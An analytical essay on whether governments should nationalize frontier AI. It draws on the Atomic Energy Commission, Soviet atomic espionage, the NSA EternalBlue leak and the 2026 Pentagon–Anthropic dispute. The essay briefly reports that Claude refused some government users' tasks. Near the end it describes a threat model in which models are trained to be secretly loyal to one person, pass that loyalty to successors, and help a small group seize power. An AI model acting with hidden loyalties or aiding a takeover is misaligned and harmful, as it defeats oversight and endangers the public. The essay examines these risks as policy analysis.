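Calls to nationalize AI began at least a year before Aschenbrenner's essay. In the 2023 Politico essay *There's Only One Way To Control AI*, Charles Jennings, the former head of an AI company, urged the US government to nationalize "key parts of AI." He described how, in 2014, a colleague showed a face-recognition system a photo of his young son. Out of 14,000 faces, the system picked the father's as the third closest match. Nobody had taught it to look for family resemblance, and the engineer who wrote the algorithm couldn't explain how it had found one.

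Jennings concluded that transparency rules wouldn't help much, since he had full access to that system and still didn't understand it. He opposed a pause because China would gain from it, and he thought approval rules like those for new drugs would hurt small companies. He compared leaving AI to the market to Truman trusting Westinghouse with nuclear bombs. He therefore proposed a "Humane AI Commission," run by experts and as apolitical as possible, to control the most advanced models. *What AI nationalization could really look like* (2026) says he modeled it loosely on the Atomic Energy Commission. Alexander Hartley's *To Whom Does the World Belong?* (2024), in the Boston Review, took up the comparison and described the Atomic Energy Commission as fairly well insulated from day-to-day politics.

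Others borrowed from nuclear history for narrower purposes. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) called for a crash program on safety. OpenAI's leaders proposed an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world. Watson rejected that model in *IAEA AI Model Has Already Failed*.

In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a paper for the free-market R Street Institute, Thierer (2023) argued that nuclear controls wouldn't transfer to AI because uranium and centrifuges are scarce and have few uses, while computing power and data are easy to get and have endless uses. The world had more than 63,000 nuclear weapons in the 1980s and fewer than 14,000 by the time he wrote, but he thought nobody could tell how much of the decline was due to treaties and how much to the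 expense of making bombs. He added that people can do AI research at home on ordinary hardware. This is true of small models, but hardly anyone can afford to train the largest ones. At least until someone copies its weights, a frontier model therefore has more in common with enriched uranium than he allowed.

James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform, a group that campaigns for lower taxes, argued against nationalizing AI in *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation*, an op-ed in The Hill. He argued that the Atomic Energy Commission put weapons ahead of electricity that could have become almost free, and that its bomb tests and environmental record then discredited nuclear power altogether. He also blamed the Pentagon for delaying the internet by up to 17 years by restricting access to ARPANET, the internet's military predecessor. He cited Samuel Langley as well,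 whose federally funded flying machine cost about $1.6 million in modern money and crashed into the Potomac nine days before the Wright brothers flew on about $70,000.

Erwin's two side examples are weak. His 17 years run from 1966, when the Pentagon started work on the network, to 1983, so he counts the time spent inventing it as delay. Langley's failure illustrates well why several people should try different methods, but he had no monopoly on flight. The Commission is the example that matters because it did have a monopoly.

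### A monopoly, and then a race

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946. It gave the government ownership of fissile material, meaning the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and of the plants that made it. It also made all information about designing weapons, producing fissile material or using it for power secret until the Commission chose to release it. Lawyers call such information "born secret," because a physicist working alone could in principle create a state secret by having an idea. If Congress wrote the same rule for AI, it would cover a graduate student who thought of a better way to train a model.

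The five commissioners were civilians, but politics still influenced what the agency told the public in its first year. In July 1947 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, proposed that the Commission publish a realistic assessment of nuclear power, because the public wrongly thought it was close. Another scientist, Lee DuBridge, warned that many of their colleagues had begun to blame the Commission for the delay. According to Energy from Thorium, a site that campaigns for thorium reactors, the chairman, David Lilienthal, considered the idea but dropped it because an honest statement would have helped people who wanted to return atomic energy to military control.

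Congress reversed course in 1954, mostly for prestige. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock 2010), the official history from the Commission's successor, says that forecasters saw no immediate need for nuclear electricity, but officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop it first. One commissioner spoke of a "nuclear power race." The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the government's monopoly on technical data and let private companies build and run reactors under license, though the government still owned the fuel. The Commission now had to make weapons, promote nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards.

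### Did the state hold nuclear power back?

Erwin has a point about the eight years of full monopoly. Some utility executives wanted to explore nuclear power and couldn't, because the law kept the information from them. At congressional hearings in 1953, companies testified that they could make no progress until the restrictions eased.

The monopoly probably set American industry's learning back some years, but it's hard to believe it deprived anyone of free electricity. In 1948 the Commission reported that a nuclear plant would cost substantially more to build than a coal plant of similar size. The promise of electricity "too cheap to meter" came from Lewis Strauss, a later chairman, in 1954, and Walker and Wellock call it a flight of fancy that neither his agency nor the industry shared. When the law finally let companies in, few of them hurried, and by August 1955 five had announced plans.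 The country's first nuclear power plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, started up in 1957 with Commission money behind it. It produced only 60 megawatts, and Palladium's *How America Lost the Atomic Age* (2023) puts its cost at a little over $750 million in 2022 dollars.

Free-market writers disagree about which way the government erred in this precedent. In *Nuclear Power*, a paper for the American Institute for Economic Research, Bradley (2026) is at least as hostile to the state as Erwin is, and wants to remove the federal government from civilian nuclear policy altogether. But his main complaint is that the government pushed nuclear power onto the market much too early.

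In Bradley's account, the Commission offered companies free research and waived fuel charges for seven years, but they still held back because no insurer would cover a large accident. In 1957 Congress therefore passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped companies' liability at about a fourteenth of the damage that a government study estimated an accident could cause. State regulators also let electric utilities earn a set percentage on whatever they invested. Reactors were therefore more profitable than coal plants, because they cost at least 50% more. Bradley thinks that without government intervention, companies would have waited until a few good designs emerged and insurers had some experience with reactors.

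Reactor orders boomed in the 1960s. In 1963 General Electric agreed to build a 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money but attract customers. Westinghouse made similar offers, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars, but orders followed. By Walker and Wellock's count, utilities bought 4 reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966, 31 in 1967 and 17 in 1968, though Bradley's figures differ slightly. Reactors made up nearly half of the generating capacity that utilities ordered in 1967.

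Aschenbrenner cites this period in reply to people who fear that a government project would permanently shut out private firms. He says that private nuclear power flourished in the 1960s and 1970s. He is right about the 1960s, although the industry was private only in a loose sense, since it had subsidized research, capped liability and regulated profits. Many plants opened in the 1970s, but the business behind them was already failing. The first cancellation came in 1972, utilities cancelled about a hundred orders over the following decade, and they placed their last new order in 1978.

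Nationalization might also keep private firms out of AI for years. The bomb was ready in 1945, but Congress did not open the nuclear field to private firms until 1954, and no company sold a reactor that looked competitive with coal until 1963. Even nine years would be a very long wait in AI, which changes every few months.

### Why the boom ended

State ownership can't explain the collapse in the 1970s, because utilities owned the plants by then. There are several better explanations, and they overlap.

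In 2010 dollars, a nuclear plant cost less than $1 million per megawatt to build in 1967 and between $3 million and $6 million by the mid-1970s. Utilities had ordered reactors of up to 1,000 megawatts when nobody had run one much larger than 200, and many wanted their own design, so builders couldn't learn by building the same design repeatedly. A typical reactor had 40,000 valves, ten times as many as a coal plant. The owners of the Zimmer plant in Ohio converted it to coal after its expected cost reached ten times the original estimate. LandCAN's *Who Killed Nuclear Energy* puts much of the blame on the industry.

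These costs made nuclear power uncompetitive with coal. In 1969 Philip Sporn, the retired head of a large utility, estimated that nuclear power would cost twice as much as coal. Then interest rates rose, which greatly increased the cost of plants that took a decade to build, and growth in demand for electricity fell by half.

Many libertarians prefer to blame regulation. Thierer quotes the engineer J. Storrs Hall, who wrote that it "clobbered the learning curve." This is partly right, especially after 1970. Opponents brought 430 lawsuits against the regulator between 1975 and 1983, and companies had to respond to more than 2,300 proposed rules, some of them while plants were half built. In the 1960s, though, the Commission was a fairly friendly regulator. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year in 1965 to over 18 months in 1970, mainly because the Commission's workload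 grew by about 600 percent while its staff grew by about 50 percent. The larger reactors also raised unanswered safety questions, so some of the new rules would have been sensible under any system.

Public opposition grew in the same years. Opponents challenged 12 percent of applications to build plants between 1962 and 1966, and 73 percent by the start of the 1970s. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, which melted about half of a reactor's core, turned more people against new plants, but utilities had already stopped ordering them.

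ProPublica reports that the United States has completed only three reactors in the last 25 years. Some experts blame the difficulty of financing them, while the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen blame overcautious regulators. The two causes are hard to separate, since a rule change during construction shows up as a cost overrun. But utilities ordered most of today's plants before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission replaced the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975, which counts against Erwin's claim that the newer agency let companies build them.

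This history gives market liberals useful evidence, but more of it concerns subsidies and licensing than state ownership. The federal government hurried an immature technology into use and then struggled to regulate it. An AI policy of cheap federal loans, liability caps and government approval of releases could repeat both mistakes even without nationalization.

### An agency that policed itself

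The reason Congress abolished the Commission is more relevant to a government AI project. The agency was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and judging its safety. As early as 1956, it approved an experimental reactor on Lake Erie, near Detroit, despite the reservations of its own safety advisers.

The worst case began in late 1970, when researchers in Idaho tested the emergency system that every large reactor had for flooding the core with water if a pipe broke. This system had become the public's main protection as reactors grew and engineers realized that a melted core might burn through the building around it. The researchers used a model core nine inches long, and about 90 percent of the emergency water ran out through the same break that had drained the core, without reaching the core itself.

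The model was much smaller than a real reactor and differed from one in many ways, so the result didn't prove that the real systems would fail. But the Commission treated the result as a public relations problem. It had already been moving money from safety tests to a new type of reactor that it badly wanted. Now it tried to keep the results secret, and withheld them even from the Joint Committee, the panel of senators and representatives that oversaw it. It hurriedly wrote interim safety rules, hoping to avoid a debate that would slow licensing. The news got out anyway, and scientists at the Commission's own laboratories shared some of the critics' doubts.

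By then the agency was losing public trust. A student who heard one of its scientists debate a critic said the scientist sounded good but "we can't believe him. He works for the government." Critics attacked the agency over radiation limits, the hot water that power stations released into rivers, and a plan to bury waste in a Kansas salt mine, which it had announced without studying the site thoroughly. In July 1971 a federal court ruled that the agency had made a mockery of a new environmental law.

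Critics of nuclear power wanted to separate the Atomic Energy Commission's promotional and regulatory roles. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon and others who wanted faster licensing also supported the separation. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974, and the two successor agencies opened on January 19, 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). One took over research and development, and the other, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, took over safety.

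A government AI project would have the same conflict of interest, probably in a worse form. Its managers would be racing China while also deciding whether the next model was safe to train. AI companies have a similar conflict, since they test their own models and profit from releasing them, but the state can send in an outside inspector and overrule their managers. If the state builds the model, the inspector works for the same government and sees only what the project's managers choose to share. The Joint Committee was supposed to be an outside check on the Commission, but for years many of its members mostly wanted reactors built faster, and the Commission hid bad news from them.

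Supporters of the Project could answer that Congress might set up a separate safety agency from the start, which would be an improvement. But Congress took twenty years to do this for nuclear power, and the weapons program, which is the closer comparison, stayed with the agency that developed the weapons.

### Spies at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project is a better test of government protection against theft than the Commission's civilian record. It had armed guards, remote sites, censored mail and a rule that people should know only what their own work required. It employed more than 100,000 people. Germany and Japan learned almost nothing useful about it during the war, but the Soviet Union learned a great deal.

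Klaus Fuchs was a German-born Communist who had fled to Britain and become a physicist there. He came to Los Alamos in August 1944 with the British team and joined the theoretical division. In June 1945, about six weeks before the first test, he gave a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb, with a sketch and key dimensions. The hard part of that bomb is implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides. Theodore Hall, an American physicist who was barely 19 when he first approached Soviet agents, separately told them about implosion. Neither man knew the other was a spy, so Moscow could check each account against the other. Fuchs confessed in 1950 and spent nine years in a British prison. Prosecutors never charged Hall, partly because a trial might have revealed that American codebreakers were reading Soviet cables.

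The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a close copy of the one the United States dropped on Nagasaki, on August 29, 1949. The CIA had thought the most likely date was 1953.

Most estimates credit the spies with only part of the difference. In 1951 the Joint Committee put the time saved at 18 months or more. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any help from spies, which implies a saving of two or three years at most. Soviet physicists were good, and in 1951 they tested a better design of their own. Their main obstacle was a shortage of uranium, which Fuchs couldn't supply.

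So even a disastrous leak left the Soviet Union with years of mining and building to do. A government that stole a finished AI model would have much less to do, so if a state AI project leaked as badly as Los Alamos did, the loss would probably be greater. This makes tight security more urgent, as supporters of the Project can reply, but they can't assume that a government project would provide it.

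Hall later said that he had feared what the United States might do with a monopoly on atomic weapons. Vetting can catch people who need money or belong to a suspect political party, but it is less likely to catch a talented 19-year-old who changes his mind after he arrives. AI researchers often hold strong views about who should control the technology. Some who would never sell a company's secrets might leak a government's if they thought one country was about to dominate the rest.

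Secrecy after the war didn't preserve the monopoly either. The 1946 law cut off even Britain from American nuclear secrets, though its scientists had helped build the bomb, but Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. Three MIT scholars, whom Bradley quotes, concluded that secrecy held back commercial nuclear power in the United States without stopping other countries from developing it.

### The stolen hacking tools

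Governments have had decades since then to improve. In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, Poneman (2024) argues that the Energy Department, which inherited the Commission's laboratories, could apply its nearly 80 years of experience guarding nuclear secrets to AI. His proposal is much closer to guarding AI companies than to taking them over, since the department would work with several of them at once, lend them its supercomputers and protect their intellectual property.

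A more recent and less encouraging loss is a closer match for AI because it involved software. In August 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that belonged to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency. In April 2017 the group released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The next month attackers, whom the US government later identified as North Korean, used it in WannaCry, a program that spread to around 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. In June the Russian military used it in another attack, NotPetya, which did roughly $10 billion of damage. The NSA is as specialized in protecting digital secrets as any government body, yet years later nobody had publicly established how the group got the tools.

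The NSA had reportedly known about the flaw that EternalBlue exploited for more than five years. It kept the flaw secret because a repair would have made the tool useless, and it told Microsoft only after apparently learning that the tool had been stolen. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, which protected the computers that installed it. A government that owned the best AI would face the same temptation to keep a weakness as a weapon instead of warning the public whenever its model found one in widely used software. The people deciding would often be the ones who wanted the weapon.

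These cases show that secrets held by the government can leak, but they don't show that companies leak less. Nobody has a fair comparison, because before AI few companies held anything that a hostile state wanted as badly as the bomb, and both governments and companies hide many of their losses. Government and company security are also hard to separate. Private contractors ran much of the Manhattan Project, and Harold Martin, who admitted in 2019 to taking home a huge quantity of secret NSA files, also worked for contractors.

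A libertarian might say that a company has a stronger incentive to prevent theft, because it would lose its product, whereas the NSA carried on much as before after WannaCry. This is partly true, but the company would lose only the value of the product. If a thief used its model to shut down a hospital, patients would suffer most of the harm, as they did in the 2017 attack.

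## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use its AI models. Anthropic refused. The government first threatened to force the company to comply, then tried to cut it off from federal agencies and defense contractors. The government never tried to take ownership of Anthropic, so this was soft nationalization at most. But the dispute gave critics of state control evidence of how officials would treat a frontier AI company that refused a government request, which they had mostly had to guess at before.

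### The two limits

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) contains the fullest public account of the dispute. American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before giving it top secret clearance, and in July 2025 they signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

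Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers. The military could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and help with offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and kills its targets with no human involved. These limits existed only in the contract. Once the government version of Claude is running on military systems, Anthropic can't change it, switch it off or see what people ask it, so the company was relying on the Pentagon to follow the contract.

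In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses," and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording added to every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude wasn't reliable enough to make decisions about killing people by itself. He also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law doesn't address. For example, if the law lets an agency buy location records from a data broker, an "all lawful uses" clause could let the agency use a model to turn millions of those records into a profile of everyone in a city.

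Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had plenty of other vendors that had never raised such concerns and would not hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it didn't, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk" and bar it from working with the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as too dangerous to use and the second treats it as essential.

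### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The Act gives the president several powers, which the law professor Alan Rozenshtein distinguished the day after the meeting in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026). He explains that the most routine is priority, which puts government orders ahead of other customers' and is the basis for the "DX rating" that the U.S.-China Commission proposed in 2024. The government uses this power regularly, including for software, and nobody disputed it in this case.

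The Act also lets the president require a company to accept a contract, and "allocate" materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defense requires. The government rationed aluminum and copper this way during the Korean War, and both Trump and Biden used the allocation power to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic. Presidents have otherwise barely used it in seventy years, so its limits are unclear. A separate part of the Act lets the government collect information. Biden used it to make AI companies report on their training and safety tests, which Republicans called overreach.

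Hegseth might have demanded the same Claude under a contract without the two clauses. The Pentagon could have argued that it was ordering an existing product on different terms. Anthropic could have answered that the restrictions are part of the service it sells, and that it doesn't sell Claude to anyone without them. Rozenshtein thought the Act's extremely broad language about conditions arguably favored the government.

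He might instead have demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks. That order would have been much harder to defend. The Act doesn't clearly let the government make a company produce something it doesn't already make. Some agencies read it as granting that power, but James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court, argues that Congress would have had to do so explicitly. The regulations also let a company reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. A retrained model looks much like a new product, although the government could point out that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. Courts have also become suspicious of presidents who find enormous powers in vague statutes. The Supreme Court had recently struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs on that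 ground.

The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused the government's request, saying that Congress had chosen not to give it that authority. But the FBI relied on a weaker law than the Defense Production Act, so the precedent helps Anthropic only partly. Whether the First Amendment protects Anthropic is also unsettled. If training a model involves editorial choices, an order to remove its safeguards might force the company to express values it rejects. Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* quotes an expert who said that nobody had ever used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe.

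The threat was serious despite these doubts, because disobeying an order under the Act can be a crime. A company would probably comply under protest and challenge the order in court. Rozenshtein pointed out that Hegseth didn't need to win the case as long as Anthropic believed he might. If courts allowed forced retraining, the government could get much of what it would gain from owning a lab without having to buy one.

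### The blacklisting

Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's request on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" comply.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out and threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company didn't help. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. By then the administration had apparently dropped the idea of using the Defense Production Act, according to Lawfare. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

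On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes that let the government keep risky suppliers out of sensitive computer systems. Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, justified the designation in a four-page memo. He described the company as hostile and warned that it might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. Two days after signing the memo, he emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

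More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about what the designation meant for them. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

### Two courts, two answers

Complaints under the two statutes go to different courts, so Anthropic had to sue twice. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and, on August 27, ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for public criticism of the government, and had given the company no chance to respond first. The statute in her case covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, and she held that Anthropic didn't fit the definition.

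Lin thought the official reasons were a pretext. Michael had written his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result it was supposed to justify. The reasons also changed during the case. Michael first told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off before or during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no access to models once the military was running them, the government said its real concern was that the company might secretly tamper with a later version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that it couldn't trust Anthropic. Lin ruled that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company, but she left the Pentagon free to buy its AI from someone else.

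The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported that the court declined in April to suspend the second designation. On September 25, the court upheld it by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, which isn't a matter of free speech, and that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision.

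Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the laws. The statute before Katsas covers the risk that "any person," not just an adversary, may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skillful control, whatever the motive. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by the technology trade association CCIA, warns that this reading could turn an ordinary license condition into a security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson similarly wrote in her dissent that, on the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable is certain to count as manipulating its product. She thought Congress had been worried about people who sabotage systems by deception.

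The judges also saw the facts differently. Katsas wrote that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and that a dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Judge Lin had examined what appear to be some of the same events and found little cause for concern. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some prompts until Anthropic helped fix the problem. In the overseas case, an Anthropic executive had talked to a software vendor about the military's use of Claude. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. These events are weak grounds for calling a company a security risk. But the majority's basic worry is reasonable even without them, because a military needs to know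 before a battle how its equipment will behave.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic's petition objects to the ruling for giving the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November. If both rulings stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but it can't stop those contractors from dealing with Anthropic in their other business.

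### Property on condition of obedience

Dean Ball, who had been the main staff author of the Trump White House's AI plan, published *Clawed* in Hyperdimensional in March 2026, a few days after Hegseth's announcement. It is the best-known statement of the market-liberal case against the government's actions.

Ball concedes more to the Pentagon than most of Anthropic's defenders do. Military contracts often include restrictions. A satellite company may forbid use of its service in certain countries, and the maker of a fighter jet may certify it only for certain conditions. Ball thinks Anthropic's rule on autonomous weapons partly resembles the fighter jet case, because it reflects a judgment about what today's models can do. But he also thinks the two limits feel more like policy than engineering, and that the military probably shouldn't agree to such terms. In his view, the normal way to ban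 mass surveillance is to pass a law.

Ball objected to what the Pentagon did next. It could have canceled the contract, explained why, and written a rule keeping similar terms out of classified work. Hegseth instead announced a boycott that would, on a plain reading, have stopped Anthropic from buying chips or renting computers, since every important supplier also does business with the military. It would also have forced Nvidia, Google and Amazon to sell their stakes in the company. Ball called this attempted "corporate murder," though he doubted Hegseth had the power to carry it out.

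Ball argues that a government that behaves like this has made private property conditional on obedience. He asks readers to imagine the military offering to buy everyone's Google searches and threatening to designate Google a supply chain risk if it refuses. This wouldn't quite be theft, because the government would pay, but Google's ownership would mean little if it couldn't set the terms or freely refuse. He also predicts that investors would want a higher return for funding AI and that foreign customers would look for models that Washington couldn't interfere with.

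The argument is strong against the boycott and the threat of compulsion, but weaker against the narrower designation that the appeals court upheld. Even a very large customer doesn't take a company's property when it stops buying from it, and Ball's own alternatives would also have shut Anthropic out of classified work unless it gave in. Unlike the Pentagon's approach, though, his would have applied the same rule to every supplier without calling any of them a threat to the country. *Pentagon to Anthropic* (2026), from the libertarian magazine *Reason*, made a similar distinction. It described ending the contract as disappointing but acceptable, and instead strongly criticized the threats to compel or blacklist the company.

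The predictions about investment haven't come true so far, since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. The government told the California court that the company's rising valuation showed it hadn't suffered. Lin replied that her injunction had kept the worst measures from taking effect. So we can't tell from this history how investors would react if a government carried out such threats and won in court.

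### When rulers no longer need people

Ball is mostly worried about property. A deeper form of the objection is about obedience, and would apply even if the government paid for everything it took.

A ruler who wants to arrest a million people needs soldiers, police officers, clerks and tax collectors, and he fails if enough of them refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament. The unit's officers balked, and the coup collapsed within days.

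AI could remove the need for such people. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. Someone who controls a model's training could make it secretly loyal to one person while it appears to serve the army or the public. If models help to train their successors, they could pass that loyalty on. A small group could also keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone who might resist.

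The two uses Anthropic refused are closely related to this danger. Autonomous weapons do the work of soldiers who might disobey, and automated surveillance does the work of informers and analysts who might talk to a journalist. Anthropic said it limited weapons use because Claude wasn't reliable enough, but Amodei had also written in January about the risk of "AI-enabled totalitarianism." A perfectly reliable autonomous weapon would resolve the concern about reliability but increase the risk of totalitarianism.

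Forethought had already applied this kind of reasoning to the Project in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). The essay treats the overall question as uncertain but concentration of power as a very serious concern. If several organizations have models of similar quality, people outside any one of them can check its work, and anyone planning to seize power faces rivals who are nearly as well equipped. In a single government project, the person who commands the army also controls the only model that could help anyone resist it. The 2025 report advises governments to avoid centralizing AI development unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. It also recommends buying military AI from several suppliers and ensuring that nobody directs enough of it to carry out a coup.

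The events of 2026 suggest that this check is real but quite weak. The Pentagon lost a supplier when Anthropic refused its terms, but had another within hours. Elon Musk's company xAI had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work before the deadline. Competition usually protects customers from a stubborn seller, and here the customer was the government. Private labs can restrain a government only if several of them are willing to refuse, and punishing the first one to refuse makes the others less willing.

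Still, the refusal had effects that an objection inside a government laboratory probably wouldn't have. Anthropic had a contract to cite, money for lawyers and a business reason to fight, so judges read the Pentagon's memos and emails. Retired military officers, former judges and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic. A researcher in a secret project who objected to the same two uses would have to complain to a superior, and taking the complaint to a newspaper could be a crime.

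### The case for the commander in chief

Supporters of a government project have a serious reply, which is that in a democracy the armed forces are commanded by elected leaders whom voters can remove, and nobody elected Dario Amodei. Hegseth complained about "unelected tech executives" deciding what the military may do, and his complaint deserves consideration even from people who dislike him.

Suppose an AI company with different politics forbade the military to use its model because it thought a war to defend an ally was unjust, or because it had investors in the country the United States was fighting. Many of the people who admired Anthropic would want the government to win that dispute. Agreeing with how a company used its veto once doesn't make that veto accountable. The company's next chief executive might use it differently, and the public could do little about that.

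Michael told the courts that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any part in military operations beyond the usage rules. But if Michael's account is accurate, an officer facing an attack might have needed a company's permission to respond, which no army should accept.

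Aschenbrenner's fear of a coup by a chief executive strengthens the reply. The people who train a model can most easily give it secret loyalties, and they work for the companies. An army that bought all its AI from one firm might discover too late whom the systems obeyed. The Pentagon had a similar worry about a tampered version of Claude. It had no evidence against Anthropic, but the danger is real, and Forethought's report counts company leaders among the people who might attempt a coup. Amodei himself has argued, as Rozenshtein notes, that the government should be able to block the release of a frontier model that poses unacceptable risks, with protection against political favoritism.

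This reply wrongly equates a refusal with a command. A company that won't sell its model for some purpose can't make a soldier do anything, and the military can go to a competitor, as it did, or build its own model. The veto becomes dangerous when there is no competitor, because the company can then decide what the country's defenses are able to do. The reply is therefore strongest when there is only one lab, which a policy of keeping several labs is supposed to prevent.

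### Who could stop an abuse

A government project would answer to Congress, the courts and the voters, but secrecy would weaken oversight by all three. In the D.C. case, two of the three judges deferred to the Pentagon on national security even though the facts were largely public. They would probably defer more in a case about a classified laboratory. Elections help only if a president who loses still has to leave office. That depends on other people's cooperation, which AI might make unnecessary.

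Companies have weaker internal checks than governments, as the OpenAI board's failure in 2023 showed, but they face rivals, courts, tax authorities, police and ultimately the army. A chief executive trying to take over the country would have to defeat all of them, while a president trying to stay in power illegally would already command several. A state with exclusive control of superintelligence therefore seems more dangerous than a company whose model is only slightly better than its competitors'.

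The comparison changes if one company gets far ahead. Its model might be able to defeat the state's defenses, or the state might depend on it so heavily that nobody would dare intervene. Classical liberals who want private labs therefore need the government to have enough technical skill of its own to test the models it buys, and enough suppliers that it can drop any one of them. Some libertarians won't like the government having that skill, but without it the army has to take a company's word for what its models will do.

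The security premise is therefore partly right about command. Aschenbrenner is right that no chief executive should have sole control of superintelligence and that elected officials should set the rules for military AI. Neither point requires the state to build or own the models. The government can already choose its suppliers, get priority access to computing power, and regulate what anyone may do with a dangerous product, all without owning the companies involved. In this dispute it lacked a law defining which military uses of AI are acceptable, and Rozenshtein blames Congress for leaving that to a contract negotiation.

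Supporters of the Project might answer that Congress is too slow to write such a law. Ball, who opposed the Pentagon, agrees that passing laws has become something of a joke in Washington. This is a fair criticism of relying on private labs, but the Project would also need Congress to pass a law limiting what the president could do with it. That law would be more urgent, because a president who ran the only lab would have no supplier who could refuse.

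## What happens to a laboratory that the state takes over

A president who ran the only AI lab would have no supplier who could refuse him, but he would still need the lab to work. Critics of nationalization think that even the best AI lab in the world would become mediocre within a year or two of a government takeover. Nobody has nationalized a frontier AI company, so the evidence comes from people who have worked at one, from smaller government interventions and from older state projects.

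### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Tacit knowledge is what people know how to do but can't fully explain, such as how to ride a bicycle. In an AI lab, it includes a sense of which odd results are worth investigating and which training runs will fail.

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026), jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, admits that these companies resemble heavy industry. They own land, gas turbines and enormous numbers of chips, and they use a lot of energy to turn raw data into something the rest of the economy needs. The Defense Production Act was made for businesses like that. But unlike a steel mill, an AI lab has no recipe to follow. Researchers choose some of a training run's settings by guesswork. Sometimes an experiment works brilliantly and nobody can say why, or an ordinary run disappoints and researchers have to work out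 what went wrong.

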